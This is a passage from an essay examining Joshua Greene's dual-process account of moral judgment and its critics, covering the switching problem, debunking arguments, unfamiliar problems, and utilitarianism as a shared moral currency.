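A photographer chooses the camera's mode, but in *Moral Tribes* Greene concedes that people have "no masters to tell us" when to switch (p. 143). In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2023), the psychologist Wim De Neys argues that this is a basic problem for theories of this type, which must explain how a mind knows, before it has deliberated, that it should.

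The usual answer is that deliberate thought monitors intuition and steps in when the two disagree. But they can disagree only if the person has already worked out the deliberate answer, so she must have been deliberating all along. De Neys finds that the alternatives do no better:

- A light, effortless kind of deliberation could do the monitoring. If it can find the deliberate answer, nobody needs the effortful kind, and if it can't, it has nothing to compare with the intuition.
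- A third system could compare the two answers, but it too would have to wait for the deliberate one.
- Both processes could run all the time. People would then waste effort on easy questions, and they would have to wait for the slow answer before trusting the quick one.
- People might never switch unless somebody prompts them. This is at least consistent, but it doesn't explain those who stop to think of their own accord.

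De Neys's own solution relies on his view that intuition supplies both answers. People start to deliberate when the two are about equally strong. If *I*₁ and *I*₂ are their strengths, from 0 to 1, the person's uncertainty is

*U* = 1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|.

A person deliberates while *U* is above some threshold and stops when it falls below. Suppose the threshold is 0.7. If her feeling against pushing has a strength of 0.9 and her thought of the five has a strength of 0.4, *U* is 0.5 and she answers at once. If the strengths are 0.7 and 0.6, *U* is 0.9 and she deliberates.

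In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, a response published alongside De Neys's article, Greene gives up the contrast between fast and slow and grants that people need further processing to decide between the two answers. He still believes in two processes, mainly because damage to different parts of the brain shifts patients' judgments in opposite directions. He also describes the two processes as model-free and model-based, and he now relies on these learning models for much of the distinction he used to draw with "fast and slow." In 2017 he was sympathetic to the view that speed and flexibility mattered most and that the learning models mainly made the diagnosis more precise.

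This answers the charge that there are only two intuitions of the same kind, but it doesn't explain what makes people start weighing them (the switching problem). Greene could adopt De Neys's answer to that problem.

A recent test of the older and newer models gave unclear results. Zucchelli and colleagues asked people whether someone had intentionally caused a side effect that he foresaw but didn't aim at. People usually say yes if the effect is bad and no if it is good. They took longer to judge the good effects, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of deliberation, in line with the older model. But a distracting task made people even less likely to call the good effects intentional. If deliberation had produced those denials, distraction should have made them rarer.

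If De Neys is right, Greene's advice has a practical problem, because the signal to deliberate depends on how uncertain a person feels, not on how reliable her intuitions are. Someone who has no intuition about a new problem has a *U* of 1 and will deliberate, but someone with a single intuition of strength 0.9 has a *U* of 0.1 and won't. In many conflicts between groups, each side feels sure, so nobody feels the uncertainty that would prompt them to deliberate, even though the groups disagree.

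Greene can partly answer the objection that the mind has no photographer to choose between modes. He recommends distrusting intuition when people disagree with one another or feel conflicted themselves, and a person can notice that others disagree with her without first reasoning about who is right. De Neys also accepts that surprising feedback from outside can prompt deliberation. But people have to learn to treat an opponent's disagreement as a reason for doubt, and many treat it as a sign that the opponent is wicked. The objection therefore weakens Greene's advice more than his description of the mind.

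### Reasoning that serves a feeling

A photographer in manual mode knows what picture she wants, but Greene accepts (pp. 136–137) that reasoning has no ends of its own and must take them from feeling. Harvard Magazine describes a brain-scanning study that supports this, in which Greene varied the number of people in danger and their chance of dying. When 40 people had a 95 percent chance of dying, nearly everyone would sacrifice one person to save them. When 15 people had a 50 percent chance, participants were evenly split. Expected deaths favoured the sacrifice in both cases, by 38 to one and by 7.5 to one, so many participants were evidently not just counting. As participants considered the different numbers and risks, activity increased in brain regions that also respond to the value of food and money.

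Cushman makes a similar point about model-based thinking. A person could use the same foresight to save the five, to protect her reputation or to favour people nearby. Greene replies that both kinds of judgment rest on some basic feeling about what is good, but model-free learning attaches value to types of action, while model-based thinking attaches it to goals such as happiness. He concludes that consequentialism results when people apply model-based thinking to the first principles of morality. That description is fair, but it doesn't tell people which consequences to care about.

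Reasoning can also begin after the verdict. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy the experience and keep it secret. Most people said this was wrong. They often gave reasons that the story had ruled out, such as birth defects, and some kept the verdict even after they ran out of reasons.

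A bad explanation for a judgment doesn't prove that the judgment was bad. Railton thinks Julie and Mark took a reckless risk with their relationship and were lucky, in which case people may have been right without being able to say why. Malik objects similarly to Greene's comparison between a bleeding man at the roadside, whom most people feel they must help, and a distant child who needs a donation. Nobody else is there to help the man, while the child's poverty has many causes and other people could give. People may feel differently about the two cases because they have noticed these differences. One could test this by asking about a child whom only their donation could save. If people still felt less obliged to help the child, Malik's reasons would look like rationalizations.

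Greene's most ambitious example is Kant. In the 2017 paper he imagines a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. A philosophical rat might say that it presses the lever out of duty and try to derive that duty from pure reason. Greene suspects that Kant did much the same when he tried to prove from first principles that acts his society condemned, such as lying and masturbation, were wrong in themselves.

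The suspicion is reasonable where Kant's conclusions match common feeling, but they don't always. He argued that you may not lie even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. Most people's gut reaction is to lie, so Kant was applying an explicit rule against a strong intuition, just as a utilitarian does in the footbridge case.

These cases weaken Greene's argument more than the factory presets did. People can use the manual mode to count lives, to follow a duty or to defend what they already feel, so two groups that both switch to it may still disagree.

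## From psychology to ethics: should we trust the manual mode more?

Greene thinks the psychology of moral judgment gives people a reason to deliberate and also to lean towards consequentialism, at least on new and divisive problems. He makes his main argument for this in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, a 2014 article in the journal *Ethics*. In the article, he describes a direct and an indirect route from psychology to ethics.

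Both face the old difficulty that facts about how people think don't by themselves imply anything about what people ought to do. Greene (2010), in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, accepts this, so he combines empirical premises with at least one premise about what people ought to do, which experiments can't support.

### The direct route

Greene's simplest example is about juries in death-penalty cases.

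1. Empirical: The defendant's race affects what these juries decide.
2. Moral: The defendant's race ought to make no difference.
3. Conclusion: At least some of their decisions are unfair.

In *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, Lott (2016) rejects both of Greene's routes but agrees that science can inform ethics in this way. However, the jury research only shows that people are breaking a rule they already accept, and Greene wants an example in which research challenges the rule itself. He imagines a brother and sister who grew up apart, meet as adults, fall in love and make sure they will not have children.

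1. Empirical: People condemn the couple because of an emotional response that evolved to prevent birth defects.
2. Empirical: Birth defects are not a particular danger in this case.
3. Moral: If a response evolved to prevent a danger that is absent, and there is no other reason to condemn the behaviour, people ought not to condemn it.
4. Conclusion: People ought not to condemn the couple.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument, one in which explaining why people hold a belief removes their reason for thinking it true. Greene gives a similar argument about the footbridge case in his 2010 notes.

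1. Empirical: Personal force strongly affects whether people approve of sacrificing one person to save five.
2. Moral: Personal force makes no difference to whether such an action is right.
3. Conclusion: Something irrelevant affects people's judgments about these cases, so the judgments are at least somewhat unreliable.

The 2009 survey supports the empirical premise. Approval roughly doubled when a trapdoor replaced the push. The moral premise is also hard to deny, since hardly anyone would advise a friend that killing a man to save five is wrong with a pole but fine with a trapdoor.

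### Do the experiments do any work?

Berker thinks that arguments of this kind either make a bad inference or depend entirely on a moral judgment that no experiment supports. The bad inference is that a judgment must be mistaken because an emotion produced it. People's horror at torture may come from emotion and still be right. A judgment could also be right if it comes from a mental shortcut or evolved for some other purpose. Greene agrees that none of these origins proves a judgment wrong.

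The remaining argument is about irrelevant factors, and Berker calls the neuroscience in it a "red herring". He says Greene relied on armchair reflection both to identify the feature that separates the footbridge case from the switch case and to judge that feature morally irrelevant.

Greene replies that an argument can need a moral premise and still depend on the science. The jury argument needs one too, but nobody could have learned by reflection that race was affecting the juries. He also denies that he identified personal force by reflection alone, since he and his colleagues found its effect through experiments that varied one detail at a time. He largely concedes the point about brain scans, writing that "there is nothing essentially neuroscientific about the argument".

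So Berker is right about the scans but not about the experiments in general. Königs (2018), in *On the normative insignificance of neuroscience and dual-process theory*, extends the charge of insignificance to the dual-process theory itself. This seems right for the direct route, because the researchers found the effect of personal force by asking people what they approved of, and the effect would be just as real if a single mental process produced every answer.

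Lott has a different objection, which he applies to the incest argument. He argues that if people can find a good reason to condemn the couple, the reason is good wherever the feeling came from. If they can't, they should probably stop condemning the couple, and they don't need evolutionary theory to see this. Greene's moral premise already includes the condition that there is no other reason to condemn the behaviour, so Lott thinks the evolutionary story adds nothing. Greene replies that the condition only rules out other reasons, so that people have to decide whether to trust the feeling.

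Lott's objection overlooks people who think that if an action seems wrong, that is itself some reason to believe it is wrong. The lecture notes *Greene contra Ethics* quote the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who thinks that an intuition justifies a belief unless something defeats it. If a wall looks red, that is a good reason to think it is red, until you learn that a red lamp is shining on it. The evolutionary story could matter in the same way to someone who has only the feeling that incest is wrong, but not to someone who has an independent argument against it.

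Even if the direct route succeeds, Greene gets less than he wants from it. If personal force is irrelevant, people should judge the push and the trapdoor alike, but they could do that either by approving of the push or by condemning the trapdoor. Frances Kamm, who replied to Greene's research in the same 2009 journal issue as Berker, thinks it is also wrong to topple the man by remote control. Personal force can't explain her verdict, because she objects with or without it. More than a third of the people in Greene's survey also rejected the remote trapdoor.

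Greene argues that the intuitions must be at fault. Someone who only counts deaths reaches the same answer in every version, so personal force can't be misleading them. A deontologist can accept this and conclude that people's intuitions are too lenient about killing someone by trapdoor. Greene admits that deontological thinking might be generally right and people's intuitions just an imperfect guide to it. He needs the indirect route to argue that people should distrust deontological intuitions in general.

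### The indirect route

This argument relies on the dual-process theory.

1. Empirical: Deontological judgments come mainly from automatic emotional responses, and consequentialist judgments mainly from conscious reasoning. Greene calls this the Central Tension Principle.
2. Normative: When people face unfamiliar moral problems, they should rely less on automatic emotional responses and more on conscious reasoning. He calls this the No Cognitive Miracles Principle.
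3. Empirical: Many of the moral problems that divide people are unfamiliar, and so is the footbridge case.
4. Conclusion: On these problems, people should trust their deontological judgments less and their consequentialist judgments more.

The No Cognitive Miracles Principle contains an "ought", but it is closer to advice about good thinking than to a moral rule. Greene supports it with the idea behind his camera analogy, that automatic settings work well only where experience has shaped them. He thinks the principle holds whatever people count as a good solution. Someone who wants to protect rights, for example, also needs instincts shaped by experience with the right kind of case.

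*Cognitive Miracles*, another page of the same lecture notes, supports the principle with an example from physics. People judge very quickly where a moving object will go, and they seem to rely on a crude theory in which a push gives the object a force of its own, called impetus. Newtonian physics is more accurate, but working out friction and air resistance would take too long to help anyone dodge a rock. The crude theory is false but good enough for daily life, though not for launching a satellite.

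The Central Tension Principle is more doubtful. In the experiments that asked people for two answers, most of those who ended up approving of the sacrifice had approved from the start. If consequentialist judgments also come partly from automatic processes, the No Cognitive Miracles Principle gives a reason to distrust them too.

Sackris and Dale argue that even if the dual-process theory is true, it's not clear why people should prefer one system to the other. Greene does give a reason to distrust intuition on unfamiliar problems. But the advice to rely more on reasoning is good only if reasoning handles those problems better, and reasoning can also go wrong when people lack relevant experience.

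### What makes a problem unfamiliar?

Greene calls a problem unfamiliar if people lack adequate experience of it. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, asks how much experience is adequate. If any relevant experience is enough, no problem is unfamiliar. Even learner drivers, Greene's example of people facing an unfamiliar problem, can already judge distances, follow moving objects and read signs. If people need experience of exactly the same decision, almost every problem is unfamiliar, because circumstances are never quite the same twice.

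Dale also finds Greene's examples of familiar and unfamiliar problems hard to reconcile. Greene says that people who have never been harmed by a gun have learned to fear guns from their culture. Cars are also a recent invention, and children learn about them by riding in them and playing with toy ones, yet Greene treats driving as unfamiliar. He counts poverty and war as age-old problems but global poverty and global terrorism as unfamiliar ones. Dale concludes that philosophers should abandon the concept of unfamiliarity.

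Evolution did not prepare anyone for chess, so winning a match looks like an unfamiliar problem, but *Cognitive Miracles* points out that experts rely on fast processes to do it. Their personal experience doesn't fully explain this, because their sense of a good move still helps in positions they have never seen before. People can also follow the movements in a cartoon the first time they see one, because the fast processes that track objects apply general principles that work in new situations. The lecture notes conclude that we often can't tell which problems are unfamiliar without knowing how the fast processes work, and that in ethics we arguably don't know this.

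They suggest a way round the difficulty from the psychologist Robin Hogarth, who advises people to trust an intuition if their past experience is representative of the present situation and has given them plenty of valid feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, since they play thousands of games and find out who won each one. But suppose a tournament organiser announces that the player who gets checkmated wins. The board and pieces are still familiar, but an expert will instinctively keep favouring moves that now lose. Greene thinks our intuitions about the footbridge case mislead us in much the same way.

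This answers much of Dale's criticism. The No Cognitive Miracles Principle only requires people to rely less on intuition, which they can do by degrees, so it doesn't need a sharp line between familiar and unfamiliar problems. Greene's later requirement that learners need representative data and good feedback is close to Hogarth's rule. But the rule is harder to apply in ethics than in chess, because a chess player learns from losing, while someone with a mistaken view about abortion may never get feedback that both sides would accept as valid.

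Greene offers two rough signs that a problem is unfamiliar. One is that recent cultural developments gave rise to it. The other is that people disagree about what to do even though they don't seem to disagree about the non-moral facts. When two parties disagree in this way, he says, the intuitions of at least one are wrong, and if there is no reliable way to tell whose, both should distrust their intuitions.

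But disagreement about a moral problem is weak evidence that people lack experience with it. People have been punishing wrongdoers and avenging insults for as long as anyone knows, and they still disagree about how severe a punishment should be. In his 2017 reply to Railton, Greene also says that when moral intuitions conflict, they must be wrong at least half the time. That follows only if the two sides are equally large. If 90 people out of 100 share an intuition and are right, only 10 percent are mistaken.

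The argument from disagreement also applies to reasoning. Philosophers have argued about utilitarianism for more than two centuries, and people who know all the standard arguments still disagree. If disagreement gives both sides reason to distrust their intuitions, it seems to give both sides in this dispute reason to distrust their reasoning too.

### Does utilitarianism rest on intuition as well?

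Greene thinks the unreliability of intuition hurts deontology more than consequentialism. He starts by distinguishing consequentialist thinking from consequentialism. Nearly everyone does some consequentialist thinking and agrees that, other things being equal, it is better to bring about better results. Consequentialism is the controversial claim that only results ultimately matter.

Greene thinks people reject consequentialism because it seems to give the wrong answer in certain cases, such as the footbridge and Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gets so much more pleasure from resources than anyone else that a utilitarian would apparently have to give it everything. If intuitions about such cases are unreliable, the cases are weaker evidence against consequentialism. Greene says deontologists can't benefit in the same way, because they build their theories out of such intuitions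 and can throw out a few but not all of them.

Harel, in *On the Irrelevance of Neuroscience to Moral Theory*, objects that consequentialists also have to use intuitions, and that the soundness of their theories depends on whether their practical advice is intuitively plausible. The claim that only consequences matter needs support too, and it doesn't follow from the uncontroversial claim that consequences matter. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that the principles behind utilitarianism were self-evident, meaning that people know them by a kind of intuition.

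In his 2010 notes, Greene answers that philosophers and psychologists use the word "intuition" differently. Philosophers use it for any natural, untutored judgment, which would include the judgment that turning the trolley is acceptable. For psychologists, an intuition comes from a process that people can't observe in themselves. Eight-year-olds, for example, can tell men's faces from women's but don't know which features they are using. Greene thinks that people who turn the trolley are applying a simple rule and know that they are, while people who refuse to push the man often can't say why.

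Greene cites evidence that patients with damage to emotional areas of the brain become more utilitarian. He also cites the experiment with tricky arithmetic, which later failed to replicate, and a scanning study that was unpublished at the time. In that study, disapproval of the push involved different brain regions from disapproval of turning a trolley away from one person and onto five. The patient findings remain good evidence, but they only help to explain why people refuse to push.

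Even if Greene is right about all of this, he has shown how people apply the utilitarian rule, not why they should accept it. A Kantian who refuses on principle to push also knows which rule she is applying. *Greene contra Ethics* notes that doubts about intuitions regarding particular cases can extend to moral principles that people accept without inferring them from anything else. The principle that only consequences matter may well be one of these.

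Some evidence supports Greene's claim that deontological philosophers mostly use reasoning to justify what they already feel. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and other people pairs of trolley cases in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' judgments about the cases and whether they later endorsed the doctrine of double effect. If the philosophers had derived their judgments from a settled principle, the order should have had less effect.

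Philosophers don't always work this way, though. Berker mentions that Thomson changed her mind in 2008 and argued that a bystander may not turn the trolley. She reasoned her way to a more deontological answer, which contradicts most people's judgment and the intuition with which she had started the debate about the bystander. Utilitarians can rationalize too, and Greene was a utilitarian long before he ran any experiments.

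The philosopher Thomas Nagel reviewed *Moral Tribes* in *The New Republic* in 2013, in "You Can't Learn About Morality from Brain Scans". He took Greene to be claiming that moral psychology is more fundamental than moral philosophy, and he disagreed. Nagel argued that learning what causes people to believe in individual rights, or in special duties to their families, does not settle whether those beliefs are right. He thought people have to consider that question in moral terms, and may find after careful reflection that the beliefs are sound.

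Nagel's objection works against the claim that psychology can replace moral argument, but it doesn't make psychology useless. *Greene contra Ethics* quotes Nagel's earlier book *The Last Word* (1997), where he opposes "any blanket attempt to displace, defuse, or subjectivize" moral concerns but admits that irrelevant factors easily distort moral reasoning. This leaves room for the direct route, in which a researcher identifies distortions one at a time.

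### Happiness as a common currency

Greene's case for utilitarianism depends on more than the faults of intuition. In *Moral Tribes* (chapters 6–8), he argues that it is the best available metamorality because members of every tribe already understand and care about what it measures. He is looking for what he calls a common currency, a standard that people who disagree about rights, gods and property could use together. He doesn't claim to have proved utilitarianism true.

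Greene begins by asking why people do ordinary things. Someone may go to work to earn money and want the money to feed her family. Greene thinks that if she keeps asking why she wants each thing, she will eventually come to somebody's happiness or suffering. He then asks readers to imagine a button that prevents a broken kneecap. Almost anyone would press it to spare themselves or a stranger, and would spare two strangers rather than one if nothing else was at stake. People everywhere also have some idea of impartiality, such as the Golden Rule. Greene concludes that people already have the ideas that make up utilitarianism: happiness matters, everyone's happiness matters equally, and more of it is better.

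In chapter 11, Greene calls the resulting outlook deep pragmatism. Pragmatists want to do what works, but people who disagree about the goal will also disagree about what works. To reach a compromise, herders from the individualist North and the collectivist South need some way to compare what each side gains and gives up. On health insurance, Greene would have them ask which system leaves people better off, and settle it with evidence from places that have tried different ones.

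Greene's discussion of abortion shows how this works where people disagree about more than facts. He argues that neither side can successfully defend its claim about rights, so both should consider the consequences. A ban would disrupt many people's lives and push some of them into dangerous illegal abortions. An opponent could object that abortion prevents a life that would probably be happy. Greene replies that contraception and abstinence also prevent happy lives, so this argument would rule out far too much. He concludes that abortion should be legal.

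The example also shows a difficulty with the proposal, since an opponent who believes that a fetus has a soul may value happiness as much as Greene does and still think that other things matter more. Similarly, people can all accept dollars without agreeing that everything is for sale. Greene has good evidence that happiness is a shared value, but a metamorality has to settle disputes, which requires people to agree to let happiness outweigh the values they don't share. Many of them would see this as losing the argument rather than settling it neutrally.

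Greene can say that the alternatives are worse. A dispute between two religions can't be settled by the scriptures of either, and people who appeal to rights disagree about which rights there are. Since he claims only that his standard is better than the others, an opponent should be able to name one that more people would accept. An opponent who can't may prefer to live with the disagreement, or to settle it by a fair vote, which doesn't require a shared theory of what is good.

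Deep pragmatism also faces the older objection that utilitarianism could justify slavery if enough people benefited. Greene thinks this objection confuses happiness with wealth. A slave owner may become much richer but only a little happier, while the slave loses almost everything that makes life worth living. He thinks that in the real world slavery will never increase total happiness. This is a plausible claim about human beings, but Rawls and other critics want a theory on which slavery would be wrong even if it did.

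In the 2010 notes, Greene himself raises the further problem that it seems circular to defend consequentialism by pointing to its good consequences. His example is world poverty, which he says might end quickly if everybody thought about it as a consequentialist does instead of relying on feelings that respond mainly to victims nearby. But many deontologists also think that rich people should give much more to the poor, so the two theories don't have to conflict on this example.

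The book ends with six rules:

1. In a moral controversy, consult your moral instincts but don't trust them.
2. Use talk of rights to end arguments, not to make them. Greene thinks such talk is useful for protecting things that are already settled, such as the ban on slavery.
3. Focus on the facts, and make others do the same.
4. Beware of biased fairness.
5. Use the common currency.
6. Give.

The first rule is only for controversies, since Greene still trusts moral feelings in everyday life.

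### Less calculation in everyday life

In *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition*, Freiman (2015) grants Greene's psychology and utilitarianism but argues that Greene should trust everyday intuitions even more than he does. Freiman's example is a taxi passenger who runs off without paying.

Suppose the fare is $20, and chasing the passenger or going to the police would cost the driver $60 worth of work. A utilitarian driver would see that she could do more good by letting him go, earning the $60 and giving it to charity. Other passengers will never hear about it, so it won't change what they expect. But if every utilitarian driver reasons this way, passengers will learn that nobody punishes fare dodgers, more of them will run off, and everyone will be worse off. Drivers who are angry enough to chase a cheat at a loss help prevent this.

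One solution is for the drivers to follow a rule of punishing fare dodgers because the rule has good results. Philosophers have long objected that if the only reason for such a rule is that it does the most good, a driver who can see that breaking it would do more good in this case has the same reason to break it. The rule protects the drivers' cooperation only if they don't keep checking whether following it does the most good.

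Freiman concludes that Greene needs self-effacement, an idea he traces to Sidgwick. A moral theory is self-effacing if people achieve its aims better when they don't believe it. On this view, the drivers should think that cheats deserve punishment, not merely that it is useful to think so. Freiman believes that people can do this in their personal conduct and still use happiness as the common currency for laws and institutions.

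Greene accepts part of this. He writes that it is good that people don't normally have to think about whether to keep their promises or look after their children. But a person who follows Greene treats these feelings as reliable tools, while Freiman wants her to believe them. It is hard to see how a reader of *Moral Tribes* could believe them after learning that they are tools. Still, people do something similar when they love their own children without asking whether evolution had a purpose in making them do so, and also vote on school budgets that treat all children equally.

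Freiman's example also challenges the link between gut reactions and small groups. The anger evolved among familiar people, but it also works well between taxi drivers and passengers in a big city, who are strangers and will never meet again. It works because it makes cheating risky. An intuition can be useful in conditions very different from those that produced it, so the novelty of a problem is not enough to show that a feeling about it will mislead us.

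### The psychology without the ethics, and the ethics without the psychology

A deontologist can accept Greene's whole account of how people make moral judgments, but she then has to be more careful about which judgments she uses as evidence. *Greene contra Ethics* sets out a modest version of his argument for this. Fast processes are unreliable in unfamiliar situations. Philosophers rely on these processes when they judge imaginary cases without inferring their verdicts from anything else, and the cases are unfamiliar. So philosophers shouldn't use these verdicts as premises if they want to show that their conclusions are true.

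This version doesn't rely on a claim about which factors are morally irrelevant, so it avoids Berker's complaint about armchair judgments. It also favours no ethical theory. It would undermine much of the method that Thomson used in 1985, but philosophers could still use trolley cases to find out how people think or which judgments are consistent with one another. It depends on the claim that trolley cases are unfamiliar, which Kamm and others who have spent decades on them might dispute. Hogarth's rule gives a reason to doubt that their practice helps, because nobody tells a philosopher whether she got a trolley case right.

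In *Is Deontology a Heuristic?*, Sunstein finds the research consistent with the view that deontological thinking is a mental shortcut, or heuristic, that generally works well but sometimes misfires. If so, the research could matter for law, including arguments about retribution, free speech and cost-benefit analysis. A deontologist would not accept that her theory is only a shortcut, but she could agree that people's feelings about punishment sometimes go too far, and use experiments to find out when.

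Rawls described how people test moral principles against their judgments about cases and adjust both until they fit, which he called reflective equilibrium. In his 2017 paper, Greene proposes that they also consider how reliable the processes behind the principles and judgments are, and he calls this "double-wide" reflective equilibrium. He expects this to make consequentialism more attractive, but someone who rejects that conclusion could use the same method. They could find that some deontological judgments survive the test, such as the judgment that race should not affect a jury.

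Someone can also accept the ethics and reject the psychology. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick defended utilitarianism without any knowledge of the DLPFC. Greene points out that the founding utilitarians opposed slavery and argued for free speech, women's rights and even gay rights when these causes were unpopular. None of their arguments would fail if a single process turned out to produce every moral judgment. The same is true of the common currency, which depends on people caring about happiness, not on their having two kinds of moral thinking.

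A utilitarian would lose Greene's explanation of why the counterexamples feel so convincing. She could no longer say that pushing someone off a bridge seems wrong because of an alarm built for ordinary violence. She would have to accept that the intuition counts against her theory, or argue that a society in which nobody does this is happier in the long run. She would also need another basis for deciding when people should stop and think. Hogarth's rule could provide one, because people can ask whether their experience has been representative and their feedback valid without knowing how many processes produce their judgments.
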